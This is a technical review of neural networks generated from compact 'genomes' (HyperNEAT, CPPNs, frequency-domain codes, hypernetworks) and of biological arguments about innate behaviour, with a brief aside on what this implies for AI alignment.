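# Neural networks grown from compressed genomes: experiments on how much innate behaviour and motivation a small specification can install

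## Why a genome cannot list a brain's connections

An artificial neural network is a computer program in which many simple units, called neurons, pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two neurons has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the first affects the second. Most of what a network can do depends on its weights, which usually start out random and become useful through training. In a smaller line of research, inspired by biology, a short list of numbers or rules, called a genome, generates all the weights of a much larger network. Researchers then test what that network can do before it has learned anything.

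The puzzle behind this work is how animals inherit abilities through a genome that seems far too small to describe their brains.

### Abilities that come before learning

Cellar spiders of the species *Physocyclus globosus* leave their mothers about ten days after hatching, build webs and start catching prey, according to *Heuristic test reveals little effect of learning and maturation*. In *Complex behavioral plasticity is not reduced in spiderlings with miniature brains*, spiderlings of an orb-weaving species that had to build in cramped spaces changed their webs as adults do on 16 of 17 measures. The paper attributes this to pre-programmed responses to small spaces. If so, the spider inherits something more like a rule, with the available space as one of its inputs, than a fixed sequence of movements.

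*The smell of fear* (Rosen, Asok and Chakraborty, 2015) reviews experiments on TMT, a single molecule from fox faeces. Laboratory rodents whose ancestors have not met a predator for generations freeze the first time they smell it. Butyric acid, which is acrid but has no link to predators, makes rodents keep away without much freezing, so unpleasantness alone does not explain the reaction. Sprague–Dawley and Long–Evans rats freeze, Wistar rats do not, and mutant mice that lack one class of smell-sensing neurons show no fear of TMT. The effect is much weaker in field studies than in the laboratory, according to *Wild Norway Rats Do Not Avoid Predator Scents When Collecting Food*, so these results are a poor guide to how wild rats behave around foxes. They are still decent evidence that a rat can react to a particular chemical without having learned what it means.

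It is fairly clear that deer mice do not learn how to build their burrows from their parents. Closely related species dig burrows of different length and complexity, and young mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, uses this case among others to argue that most animal behaviour comes from the genome.

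### The arithmetic

DNA has four kinds of base, so each position can carry at most two bits. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) compares this capacity with the size of a full wiring list, starting with the roundworm *C. elegans*. The worm's genome has about 10^8 base pairs and can hold up to about 2×10^8 bits. Its nervous system has 302 neurons. A table with a row and a column for every neuron has 302² = 91,204 entries, so recording whether each possible connection exists takes about 9×10^4 bits, and recording the strength of each connection multiplies that by a small factor. The genome could hold the yes-or-no table about two thousand times over, so a worm could inherit its wiring as a list.

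The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections. It holds on the order of 10^9 bits, only about ten times as much as the worm's, while the cortex has about 10^10 neurons. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that even a sparse list of cortical wiring, which leaves out absent connections, might need at least 10^15 bits, five to six orders of magnitude more than the genome holds.

Zador did the calculation for the whole brain, with a similar result. He assumes 10^11 neurons with at least 10^3 synapses (connections) each, which makes 10^14 synapses. Specifying the target of one synapse among 10^11 neurons takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits, so the full list takes 3.7×10^15 bits. The genome has only 3×10^9 nucleotides. Zador describes the shortfall as at least six orders of magnitude. At two bits per nucleotide, it is a factor of roughly 600,000, slightly less than he states, but a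 factor of two doesn't affect the argument, and his calculation also leaves out the bits for the strength of each synapse.

Genome size is only an upper bound on how much DNA transmits about the brain's wiring, because the same DNA also has to provide for the rest of the body. It is also a crude measure. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as the human one, but it is unlikely to inherit 40 times as much knowledge. The genome probably holds well under 10^9 bits of information about the brain, though neither paper estimates the amount.

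A genome of *n* bits can take at most 2^*n* forms, so with everything else equal it can lead to at most 2^*n* different brains. Vastly more wirings are conceivable, and nearly all of them are impossible to produce from a genome of that length. This limits the number of possible brains, but not their size. The genome is too small to list every connection separately, but the count does not show how much useful ability a shorter description could convey.

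### Zador's case for wiring rules

Zador's argument begins with how little time animals have to learn. Artificial networks often need millions of labelled examples, which children plainly do not get. One possible explanation is that animals have a much better learning algorithm that works on unlabelled experience. Zador grants that such an algorithm may exist but doubts that it could fully explain the difference, because many animals function well after 10^6 seconds of life (about twelve days) or even 10^5 (a little over one day), and a colt walks within hours.

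Zador then gives a reason to expect this from natural selection. Suppose one species has 98 per cent of its mature performance at birth, and a competitor has 50 per cent and needs a month of learning to catch up. Other things being equal, the first species outcompetes the second, since more of its young survive the month and its generations are shorter. Zador acknowledges that a mixture of inheritance and learning can do better where the surroundings change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal, for example, may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the groves are.

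Zador concludes from these premises and the arithmetic that the genome must specify rules for wiring. Such rules can be short. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size, and a rule about chemical markers on cell surfaces can direct one type of neuron to connect to another. Zador adds that the genome's limited capacity may even help by acting as a regularizer, a constraint that pushes a learner towards simpler solutions, which may generalize better to new situations.

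For large brains, the conclusion that a genome must encode wiring rules rather than list connections seems very hard to avoid. The claim that *most* behaviour is innate is weaker, because it rests on striking examples and the selection argument rather than on a count of behaviours. Zador also calls humans an outlier who spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. Shuvaev and colleagues add that the familiar developmental rules are good at producing repeated modules, such as those of the retina, but that a repeated module does not contain knowledge as specific as how to build a web or which smell means a fox is near. Researchers use the computer models to test whether a short rule can encode such knowledge.

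### The terms of the computer models

Most modern networks get their weights from gradient descent. The procedure measures the network's error on some examples, calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the error, moves each weight a small step that way, and repeats this many times. This report uses "per-parameter gradient training" to mean training in which the error signal adjusts every weight directly. A network of *N* neurons with every possible connection has *N*² weights, plus perhaps *N* parameters for the neurons' thresholds.

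In the models that follow, the **genome** is the small set of numbers or rules that an optimization procedure improves. The **decoder** is the fixed procedure that turns the genome into a larger network, standing in for biological development. That network performs the task and is called the phenotype network, or **p-network**. A **direct encoding** is a genome that lists every weight separately, which the worm's genome is large enough to do. An **indirect encoding** is a genome that holds a rule or function for generating the weights.

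In a toy network of 1,000 neurons on a sheet, suppose the weight between neurons *i* and *j* falls off with the distance *d*ᵢⱼ between them as *w*ᵢⱼ = *a*·exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ/*b*). A direct encoding of this network has a million entries, while the indirect encoding has two, *a* and *b*. The decoder consists of the formula and the neurons' positions.

The **compression ratio** is the number of parameters in the p-network divided by the number in the genome. Here it is 500,000, but that means little because a network like this probably cannot do anything interesting. Shuvaev and colleagues generated a more useful network, which recognizes digits and has 636,010 parameters, from a genome of 1,973, a ratio of 322. These ratios are based on parameters, not bits, so they are not directly comparable with the biological gap of five to six orders of magnitude. One parameter can take many bits to store, and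 the ratio leaves out the information in the decoder.

These models use two nested optimization loops. The **outer loop** changes the genome across generations, as evolution does, and the **inner loop** trains a single network within its lifetime, as learning does. The comparison to evolution is loose, since the outer loop in some of these models is gradient descent. **Innate performance** is a generated network's score before the inner loop trains it.

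### The genome as a generative model

In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) find all the usual metaphors for the genome, as an indirect encoding, inadequate. A genome is unlike a blueprint because most of its parts do not correspond to parts of the animal. Calling it a program suggests explicit instructions that run in series. A recipe is closer, because it leaves the chemistry of baking to the oven, but they find this metaphor too vague to turn into a theory.

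Mitchell and Cheney propose an analogy with the variational autoencoder, a neural network with a narrow middle. Its first half, the encoder, compresses examples, such as pictures of horses, into a few numbers, and its second half, the decoder, expands those numbers into a picture again. This works only if the numbers capture what horses have in common, and changing them slightly then produces pictures of new horses. In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, the genome is the compressed middle and development is the decoder. On this view, a gene does not correspond one-to-one to a feature of the body. Many genes jointly constrain each feature, and noise in development means that even identical genomes produce somewhat different individuals.

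Mitchell and Cheney acknowledge limits to their analogy with an autoencoder. An autoencoder has one decoder, whereas an embryo must build its own decoders as it grows, one cell type after another. The fertilised egg also supplies proteins and a particular packaging of the DNA, although the previous generation's genomes directed the making of these. And the genome need not encode how proteins fold or how membranes stretch, because these follow from physics and chemistry. Part of the order in a finished brain therefore comes from outside the DNA sequence. This does not weaken the arithmetic, which concerns only what the sequence can list. Their proposal is conceptual and leaves open basic questions, such as what the compressed variables physically are.

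### What the word "innate" can hide

Some scientists have long objected to the whole vocabulary of innateness. Konrad Lorenz, a founder of ethology (the biological study of animal behaviour), held that the concept was essential for understanding how behaviour evolves. The comparative psychologists T. C. Schneirla and his student Daniel Lehrman disagreed. *A Discussion on Instinct, Paris, 1954* (Kohn, 2024) recounts how Lehrman's 1953 critique of Lorenz revealed deep disagreement between the two fields. Lehrman accepted that selection shapes behaviour. In a later summary, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics*, he wrote that selection favours genomes that guide development, by a "devious" path, to an adaptive result "in a normal developmental environment".

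Gilbert Gottlieb's experiments on mallard ducklings, described by Grossi, Duchesne and Maney (2026) in *Developmental and dynamic systems*, show how indirect the path from genes to behaviour can be. Newly hatched ducklings prefer a mallard mother's call to the calls of other species, even after incubation in isolation. This apparently instinctive preference depends on ducklings vocalizing inside the egg, and it disappeared when Gottlieb silenced them. Silenced ducklings that heard a chicken's call before hatching came to prefer that call.

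A preference can be universal in a species and useful to it, and still depend on experience. This is a problem for definitions such as the one in *Large-scale forward genetics screening identifies Trpa1 as a chemosensor*, under which an innate behaviour needs no learning, takes the same form throughout the species and is inherited genetically. Behaviours often have some of these properties without the others, and *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* argues that inferring one from another is unreliable. The same doubt applies, at least in principle, to the fox-odour experiments, since raising a rat away from foxes does not remove every experience that might affect its response to the odour.

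The objection also affects the arithmetic. If the duckling reliably hears itself, its genome may not need to describe the call fully. Computer models mostly avoid this problem, because the experimenter knows exactly when training begins and can measure the score before it. But this makes innate performance more clearly defined in a model than innateness is in an animal, which has a good deal of activity and sensation before birth or hatching.

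### Behaviour, learning and motivation

A genome might install a behaviour, which is a particular response to a particular input, such as freezing at the smell of a fox or building a web.

A genome might instead install a way of learning and leave the content to experience. Soon after hatching, ducklings become attached to a parental object. Monteiro, Hart and Kacelnik (2021), in *Imprinting on time-structured acoustic stimuli in ducklings*, describe this process as tightly constrained by heredity, while the object depends on what the newborn happens to meet. Zador's example is the rat's map of space. Certain cells in the hippocampus, a brain region, each become active when the rat is in one particular place. Young rats form such cells the first time they explore an open space outside the nest, but which cell stands for which place changes with each environment.

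Finally, a genome might install a motivation, meaning something that counts as reward or punishment for the animal and so shapes what it later learns to do. The psychologist William McDougall put motivation at the centre of instinct in 1908. His definition, as reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that an instinct disposes an animal to attend to certain objects, feel a particular emotion when it perceives them, and have at least an impulse to act. The action can change with experience.

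TMT seems to act as a punishment that mice can learn from, as well as triggering a behaviour. In one experiment that Rosen and colleagues review, mice drank water with a flavour such as almond or vanilla while exposed to TMT, and afterwards avoided that flavour. Pairing a flavour with banana extract had no such effect. Mice do not inherit an aversion to almond water, so they must inherit an aversion to the smell of TMT and learn to avoid the flavour paired with it. Because banana is not a nasty smell, the control cannot show whether the inherited aversion is fear or disgust, but in either case the odour worked as a punishment without prior training.

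An observer who sees only that a mouse freezes cannot tell whether it inherited a reflex or an aversion, and a network's high score before training is ambiguous in the same way. The difference shows when circumstances change, because a reflex keeps producing the same response, while an aversion can lead the animal to find new ways to avoid what it dislikes.

This matters to a dispute in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. The human genome shapes our values but is too small to list the brain's connections, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in an artificial network. The dispute is over whether human values are a good guide to the values of systems trained that way. Experiments with small genomes bear on this question only so far as they show how such genomes can instil motivations, and not just competent behaviour.

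## Computing weights from neuron positions: CPPNs and HyperNEAT

If a formula makes connections weaken with distance and the genome holds only the formula's two constants, the genome is easy to evolve but can describe only one kind of network. Evolution can change how fast the weights fall off, but it can't introduce a repeating pattern or make the left half of the network differ from the right. HyperNEAT removes this restriction by letting evolution change the formula as well as its constants. Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci (2009), in *A Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks*, used it to produce working networks with over eight million connections.

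### Patterns from a network of functions

The genome in HyperNEAT is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a function that takes a position as input and outputs what should be there. Kenneth Stanley introduced CPPNs in 2007 to imitate embryonic development without simulating it. A cell's development depends partly on its position in the embryo, which must first set up chemical gradients that carry this information. With a CPPN, the programmer can supply the coordinates directly.

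Pictures are the easiest case. A program feeds the CPPN the coordinates of each pixel and colours the pixel according to the output. Each node applies a simple function, such as a sine or a Gaussian (a bell-shaped curve), and passes the result along weighted links to other nodes. A sine produces stripes because it repeats, and a Gaussian produces symmetry because it has the same value at equal distances on either side of its centre. A sine that feeds into a Gaussian gives a row of symmetrical motifs, and adding a gradient makes the motifs change gradually along the row. A handful of nodes can therefore describe a pattern of any size if it has this sort of order.

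### From positions to weights

To generate a neural network in this way, the experimenter first gives every neuron of the p-network a position. The resulting layout is called the substrate. The decoder then takes each pair of neurons that may connect, feeds the coordinates of the source (*x*₁, *y*₁) and the target (*x*₂, *y*₂) to the CPPN, and uses the output as the weight. If the output is closer to zero than a set threshold, the decoder leaves the connection out. Four coordinates pick out a point in a four-dimensional cube, hence the "hypercube" in the method's full name. (The genomic-bottleneck algorithm, a later method, gives its g-network labels for the two neurons instead of coordinates.)

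The p-network then attempts the task, and its score becomes the CPPN's fitness. The basic method does not train the p-network, so this score measures innate performance.

The outer loop is an older algorithm called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies). It keeps a population of CPPNs, breeds the ones that score well, and mutates the offspring by changing link weights or adding nodes and links. The networks start very small and grow over generations. A new node often needs several generations of adjustment before it helps, so NEAT makes similar genomes share their fitness, which protects new designs from immediate competition with mature ones. NEAT also records when each gene first arose, so it can line up the matching genes of two parents and combine them even if the parents have different structures.

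A small case can be worked by hand. Take a row of five inputs and a row of five outputs, both at positions −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and suppose that evolution has arrived at the function

*w* = exp(−(*x*₁ − *x*₂)²/0.25) − 0.5.

This is a Gaussian of the difference between the two positions, shifted down by a half. The *y* coordinates drop out because each layer is a single row. There are 25 pairs of neurons but only five possible distances between them. The threshold is 0.2.

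| Distance | Pairs | Output of the function | Weight after the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 8 | −0.132 | no connection |
| 1 | 6 | −0.482 | −0.482 |
| 1.5 | 4 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.500 | −0.500 |

Seventeen connections remain. Each output neuron has a positive weight from the input directly opposite, no connection from that input's immediate neighbours, and negative weights from inputs farther away. A signal at one position therefore excites the matching output and suppresses distant ones.

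The function does not depend on the number of neurons, so the decoder can also apply it to 100 inputs and 100 outputs spread evenly over the same range, which gives 10,000 pairs. The function crosses the threshold at distances of about 0.30 and 0.55. Weights are positive below the first distance, absent between the two, and negative beyond the second. An output near the middle gets positive weights from 29 inputs, none from 26 and negative weights from 45. This is the same pattern at a finer resolution, and the genome still has two constants.

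The compression ratio has risen from 12.5 to 5,000, although the genome is no better. An experimenter can make the ratio of any HyperNEAT genome as large as they like by adding neurons. The larger network may not behave like the smaller one, because the positive weights into a middle output now add up to about 11.5 instead of 0.5. The experimenter may have to rescale the weights before the neurons respond as they did.

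Stanley and colleagues tried HyperNEAT on food gathering and on visual discrimination, and the networks with over eight million connections come from the second task. If every neuron on one square sheet connects to every neuron on another, each sheet must measure at least 54 by 54 neurons to reach that number. The researchers also applied one CPPN to substrates of increasing density, as in the example. An evolutionary search would struggle badly to adjust eight million separate weights, and HyperNEAT avoids this by searching the much smaller space of CPPNs. But those eight million weights follow a pattern that a small function can describe, so their number doesn't show how the method would cope with a task that needs many unrelated weights.

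### Regular and irregular problems

Clune, Stanley and colleagues (2011) tested this directly in *On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity*. By regularity they mean how much a structure's description can be compressed, usually because the structure has symmetries or repeated parts. Earlier studies had often found that indirect encodings beat direct ones, but on problems that were highly regular or whose regularity nobody had measured. Clune and colleagues built three problems with adjustable regularity. They mainly compared HyperNEAT with a version of NEAT that directly encodes a network with the same number of neurons.

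The first problem was to match 81 target weights for a network with nine inputs and nine outputs. The targets ranged from all identical in the most regular version to all random in the least regular, with nine versions in between that mixed the two. Each run had a population of 1,000 and lasted 1,000 generations.

HyperNEAT was ahead early on when at least 60 per cent of the weights were the same. By the end, it won only when all the weights were identical. The two methods tied when 90 per cent were identical, and the direct encoding won on every less regular version. In the 90 per cent case, HyperNEAT set all the weights to the common value within a few generations, but then failed to correct the other 10 per cent over hundreds more generations.

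The worked example shows why exceptions are hard to encode. Changing either constant in the formula changes many weights at once. To alter just one of the 10,000 weights, evolution would have to add something like a narrow bump to the function, which takes about four numbers: two for the bump's position, one for its width and one for its height. A direct encoding needs only one number, because a weight's place in the list identifies its connection. A genome can encode a few exceptions this way and stay short, but with thousands of them it would end up longer than the list.

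Matching a list is an artificial task because each weight can be right or wrong independently of the others. In the second problem, called bit mirroring, the weights interact. Each neuron on a 7-by-7 input sheet receives a 1 or a −1, and a particular output neuron, its target, has to reproduce that value. The right solution has one positive connection from each input to its target and no others. The problem is most regular when every target is in the same row and column as its input. Clune and colleagues made it less regular by moving targets to random rows or columns.

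HyperNEAT solved the most regular version perfectly in eight of ten runs. Its scores fell as the targets became more scattered, while regularity made no difference to the direct encoding. HyperNEAT still stayed ahead on every version at this size, probably because "one connection on, all the others off" is a pattern that repeats for all 49 inputs. When Clune and colleagues shrank the sheets, leaving fewer repetitions, the direct encoding overtook HyperNEAT.

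On both problems, a small amount of regularity did not improve HyperNEAT's performance. In bit mirroring, for example, it did significantly better only once more than half the targets shared a row or column with their inputs. So a task may have some regularity but too little for this kind of genome to benefit from.

### Four-legged robots

In the third problem, the closest of the three to an inherited behaviour, a simulated four-legged robot had to run as far as it could in six seconds. The p-network had 800 connections. It received the angles of the robot's 12 joints, signals from touch sensors in the legs, the tilt and heading of the body, and a sine wave to help with rhythm, and it output a target angle for each joint. The scoring did not directly reward regularity. To make the problem less regular, Clune and colleagues gave 1, 4, 8 or all 12 joints a fixed error of up to 2.5 degrees,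 so that the legs no longer responded identically.

With no faulty joints, all 50 HyperNEAT runs produced coordinated gaits. In most, the four legs moved together and the robot bounded. In others, three legs moved together and the fourth moved opposite to them, rather like a gallop. The directly encoded networks mostly flailed and tripped, although a few of the best ran well. When Clune and colleagues removed the six-second limit used during evolution, on average only the HyperNEAT robots kept running beyond it. One hopes for this effect from a regularizer, since a movement that works in one cycle will probably work in the next.

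Even in the first generation, random CPPNs sometimes produced legs that moved together, while random direct encodings did not appear to. Because these genomes were still random, the coordination must have come from how the decoder works and how the neurons were laid out.

When the robot had one faulty joint or none, HyperNEAT beat both the fixed-size direct encoding and ordinary NEAT, which can add neurons to the network itself. With eight or twelve faulty joints, the direct encodings did better, though not every comparison was statistically significant. An error of 2.5 degrees in each joint, a small departure from symmetry, was enough to reverse the result.

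Compression in these robots was modest. Some of the best genomes had as few as 26 links for the 800 connections of the p-network, a ratio of about 31. In bit mirroring, the number of nodes in the CPPN rose steadily as the problem became less regular, with a correlation of 0.91. The same trend appeared in the other two problems but was too weak to be significant. This roughly fits the counting argument, by which irregular wiring takes more genome to describe.

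### Adding exceptions by switching to a direct encoding

HyperNEAT might score lower on irregular problems only because those problems are harder. Clune and colleagues tested this with a hybrid called HybrID, which runs HyperNEAT for part of the time, then lists all the weights of each generated network and evolves those lists directly. If harder problems were the only reason for the lower scores, the switch should not help much.

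On the robot task, HybrID improved on HyperNEAT by 5, 10, 27, 64 and 44 per cent with 0, 1, 4, 8 and 12 faulty joints respectively. The gains were significant from four faulty joints upwards. HybrID also beat both direct encodings on every version of the task, so its initial HyperNEAT phase contributed to the result. Clune and colleagues compare three networks before and after the switch to direct encoding. In each, the overall pattern survives and evolution alters details within it. In one, the only noticeable change is a single strong new connection.

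This is a good engineering solution, but it gives up the small genome. After the switch, the genome lists 800 weights and the compression ratio is 1. A worm's DNA has enough room to list every weight this way, but a human's does not. HybrID still shows that a compact rule can supply a good starting point, and that adjusting individual weights afterwards can improve performance a lot. Clune and colleagues suggest that in nature, learning during life could make these adjustments.

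### Who decides where the neurons go

A CPPN computes weights from neuron positions, so someone has to choose the positions. In the robot experiments, Clune and colleagues gave each leg its own row of neurons and tried four orders for the rows, with 50 runs each. Most robots bounded with all four legs together whatever the order, but the less common gaits reflected the order of the rows. All four robots that moved their left legs together, in opposition to the right legs, came from the order that put the rows for the left legs next to each other. All seven that paired the front legs came from orders with the front-leg rows adjacent. In 23 of the 25 gaits with one leg out of step with the others, that leg's row was at the far end of the sheet of neurons.

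Clune and colleagues present this as a useful feature because it lets an experimenter build in knowledge about the task. But it makes it harder to tell how much ability a small genome can hold. If a sheet for playing draughts puts neighbouring squares next to each other, the genome doesn't have to encode which squares are neighbours. In earlier experiments that Clune and colleagues reanalysed, placing the robot's input and output neurons at random made HyperNEAT perform worse and made its genomes larger. The genomes apparently had to encode some of the information that the good layout had supplied.

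The problem is worse for hidden neurons, which lie between the inputs and outputs. An input for the left knee has an obvious place on the sheet, but the experimenter has to guess how many hidden neurons there should be and where to put them. A bad guess limits every network that evolution can produce. Risi, Lehman and Stanley (2010) addressed this in *Evolving the Placement and Density of Neurons in the HyperNEAT Substrate* with a variant called evolvable-substrate HyperNEAT, or ES-HyperNEAT.

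ES-HyperNEAT uses the pattern of weights produced by the CPPN to decide where to place hidden neurons. Where the weights are nearly uniform, extra neurons would only duplicate one another, but where they vary a lot within a small area, a single neuron would miss most of the detail. The method therefore divides the space of possible connections much as a quadtree divides a picture, cutting a square into quarters and then cutting up the quarters that still contain detail, and places hidden neurons according to the result. This means the genome needs no separate list of neuron positions.

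Risi and Stanley (2011), in *Enhancing ES-HyperNEAT to Evolve More Complex Regular Neural Networks*, found that an iterated version of the method outperformed the original HyperNEAT on more complex tasks. They credit this partly to its ability to evolve networks with limited connectivity and to elaborate on existing structure. In *An Enhanced Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving the Placement, Density, and Connectivity of Neurons* (2012), they applied ES-HyperNEAT to maze navigation, a problem with several tasks, and an artificial retina problem that calls for separate modules. They also showed that starting evolution from a CPPN biased towards a certain kind of layout makes the search easier, although this brings the designer's knowledge back in through the first genome. The experimenter also still chooses where to place the inputs and outputs.

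### Deciding separately whether a connection exists

Another drawback of basic HyperNEAT is that a single number determines both the strength of a connection and whether it exists, so a connection can be absent only where the weight is close to zero. In the worked example, connections are missing at distance 0.5 because the function happens to change sign nearby. If the task called for short connections only, evolution would have to flatten the function to near zero at long distances without disrupting its shape at short ones, and the weak connections at 0.5 would still fall below the threshold.

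The remedy is to give the CPPN a second output, called the link expression output, which works as a gate. The decoder creates a connection only if the gate is positive, and takes the connection's weight from the first output. Replacing the threshold in the example with the gate *e* = 0.75 − |*x*₁ − *x*₂| leaves the pattern of weights unchanged. The network keeps the five connections at distance 0, each with weight 0.5, and the eight at distance 0.5, each with weight −0.132, and loses the rest.

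A gate like this makes it easier to evolve modules, which are groups of neurons with many connections to each other and few to neurons outside the group. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (Fehrman, Morra and Naumann, 2026) cites earlier work that found this benefit and uses the gate in its own version of HyperNEAT.

### One genome for a growing brain

In all the experiments so far, a network has to work only once it is complete, but a young fish has to swim and feed while its brain is still growing. Fehrman and colleagues asked whether one CPPN could generate a working network at every stage of growth. This is a harder test of the claim that a CPPN can be reused on a larger substrate, because as a brain grows denser, its neurons also move and their dynamics change.

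The experiments used two substrates. One loosely follows the visual and motor system of a young fish and grows from 80 to 164 recurrent neurons (neurons that can feed signals back to one another, so that past activity affects the present). The other is an abstract ring that grows from 20 to 296. From age 0 to age 1, as they gain neurons, both substrates also expand, their sensory cells double in number and their neurons come to respond twice as fast. On each substrate, the simulated animal did not have to learn anything during its life. Its task was either to turn and swim along with a moving pattern of stripes, as real fish do (the optomotor response), or to swim towards a light that kept changing position.

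The CPPN received the usual four coordinates, the differences between them, and the animal's age. Fehrman and colleagues scored these age-aware genomes on their average performance at 3, 5 or 15 ages. For comparison, they evolved ordinary HyperNEAT genomes on only the youngest network or only the fully grown one. They ran each of the five conditions five times for every combination of task and substrate, with populations of 100 over 200 generations. Every genome had 15 trials per generation. They then tested the evolved genomes at 11 ages, most of which they had not used during evolution.

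Genomes evolved at a single age generally failed at others. With the fish substrate and the moving stripes, the best genome from the youngest network hardly responded at the later ages that Fehrman and colleagues examined, and the best from the grown network often spun round. The age-aware genomes kept much higher and steadier scores throughout. Evolving them at three ages (0, 0.5 and 1) was often enough. With stripes on the ring substrate, all five of the three-age runs stayed stable over the whole period. Swimming towards the light was less reliable.

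When Fehrman and colleagues deleted every neuron born after age 0, the ordinary HyperNEAT genomes from the youngest network still failed later on. The movement of the original neurons and the change in their speed were therefore enough to ruin the behaviour, even without new neurons. The fish substrate doubles in width and length, so the old function has to supply weights for positions where selection never tested it. In the worked example, by contrast, the 100 neurons occupied exactly the same range as the five.

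The results are less clear about whether the CPPN needs to know the animal's age. The age-aware genomes had both the extra input and selection at several ages, and no group was selected at several ages without the input. Fehrman and colleagues point out that in 58 of the 60 age-aware runs, the final CPPN had an active path from the age input to an output. But each possible link from the age input starts out present and switched on with a probability of 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, so about 95 per cent of random starting genomes should already have such a path. The 58 runs are therefore weak evidence that evolution used the age input. The age-aware genomes might have succeeded largely through a simple function of position that works tolerably well at all ages.

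The set-up also specifies much of the network outside the genome. Fehrman and colleagues acknowledge that they fixed in advance when each neuron appears, where it sits at each age and which regions may connect to which, so evolution had to find only the weights and the gate. An animal's genome has to provide for the growth as well.

Still, these networks do something useful from the moment they exist, without training, and they keep doing it as the brain changes around them. The behaviour is also somewhat flexible. Several of the animals on the ring substrate swam in circles, which Fehrman and colleagues interpret as scanning for a light that may have moved out of range. Light was a reward only in the outer loop, where it determined which genomes reproduced. Nothing treated it as a reward during the animal's lifetime, so the experiment is evidence of inherited steering but not of an inherited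 liking for light.

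## Other compact codes, and how to count the size of a genome

CPPNs can encode symmetry and repetition with few parameters but need more for exceptions. Other decoders start from computer programs, cosine waves, learned summaries of layers, grammars or random numbers, and each encodes different networks compactly. They also show how hard it is to state the size of a genome. Two people can report compression ratios for the same network that differ a thousandfold without either making an arithmetic error.

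### The shortest program that prints the weights

In principle, the most compact code for a network is the shortest computer program that prints its weights. The length of that program is the network's Kolmogorov complexity. A million ones have low Kolmogorov complexity because a short loop prints them, but for most strings of random digits no program is much shorter than the string itself. The length also depends on the programming language, but changing the language alters it by at most a constant, because a translator between two languages has a fixed length. This constant hardly matters for a huge object, but it can be much larger than the length of a small program.

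No procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, partly because there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever stop. A search can still find short programs. Jürgen Schmidhuber searched for them in *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997), using a method based on Levin search, which gives shorter programs more running time. Each program writes out a network's weights, and the search accepts the program if the network gets every training example right.

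*Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity* (Piepenbrock and Brugman, 2020) reproduced two of the experiments. In one, a network with 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, had to output the number of ones. It can do this for every input only if all 100 weights are 1. Given three training examples, the search found the program 1, 0, 2, 0 for a simple machine with 13 instructions. The first two numbers write the contents of memory address 0 as the next weight, and the last two jump back to address 0. The program begins at address 0, so the machine keeps writing the program's first number, 1, until it has set every weight. The network then counted correctly on all the test examples. Gradient descent would do poorly here, because it leaves a weight unchanged if its input is 0 in all three training examples.

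Schmidhuber described his tasks as toy problems, and the four-number program shows why the method is hard to scale up. Changing its third number from 2 to 3 turns the jump into a stop, so the machine writes one weight and halts. An outer loop that relies on small improvements will find few of them when changing one number can alter the program's output this much.

### Cosine waves

A code that changes smoothly avoids this problem. Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber, in *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, replaced the instructions with the coefficients of cosine waves. Koutník, Schmidhuber and Gomez (2012), in *A Frequency-Domain Encoding for Neuroevolution*, set out the decoder in full. For a row of *N* weights, numbered from 0 to *N* − 1, it computes

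*w*ₖ = (1/√*N*) · (*c*₀ + 2 Σ *c*ₙ cos[π*n*(*k* + ½)/*N*]),

where the sum runs from *n* = 1 to *N* − 1. The coefficient *c*₀ sets the average level, *c*₁ adds half a wave across the row, and later coefficients add finer ripples. The genome contains only the first few, and the decoder sets the rest to zero. For a matrix, the decoder applies the transform along one dimension and then along the other.

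With *N* = 4, *c*₀ = 2 and *c*₁ = 1, the weights are 1.92, 1.38, 0.62 and 0.08, a smooth slope. The same two numbers can generate 1,000 weights that follow the same slope in finer steps, although the factor 1/√*N* makes each weight smaller. JPEG stores pictures in much the same way, and it saves space because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Koutník and colleagues expected neighbouring weights to be similar too, for instance when their connections come from adjacent pixels of a video image.

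As with a CPPN, encoding a single exception to a pattern of weights takes many parameters. To change one weight without changing its neighbours, the genome needs nearly every frequency. A genome with every frequency can describe any matrix, but its compression ratio is 1.

In the 2012 experiments, networks with 728 or 3,680 weights controlled a simulated ten-compartment octopus arm that had to touch a target with its tip. Evolving coefficients instead of weights cut the number of values to search by up to two orders of magnitude. It also found solutions sooner than a direct encoding did, and they were more general. The layout mattered here too, and the experimenters placed weights for neighbouring compartments next to each other in the array that the decoder fills.

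Koutnik, Cuccu and colleagues (2013), in *Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to a much larger network, with over a million weights. They considered direct encodings infeasible at even tens of thousands. The network steered a car around the track in the racing game TORCS, using video from the driver's viewpoint. The innate performance is impressive, but the task also suits the method, because much of such a network connects an image to neurons.

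### Hypernetworks and layer embeddings

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network, so a CPPN in HyperNEAT is one. Ha, Dai and Le (2016), in *HyperNetworks*, trained theirs by gradient descent instead of evolution. They passed the task error back through the generated weights and used it to adjust the parameters that produced those weights.

Their main compression experiments used convolutional networks, which recognize images by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. The hypernetwork receives a layer embedding, a short list of learned numbers that describes a whole layer or a large block of one. It multiplies and adds these numbers in two stages to produce the layer's filters. The compression comes from sharing one hypernetwork across all the layers, according to *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026).

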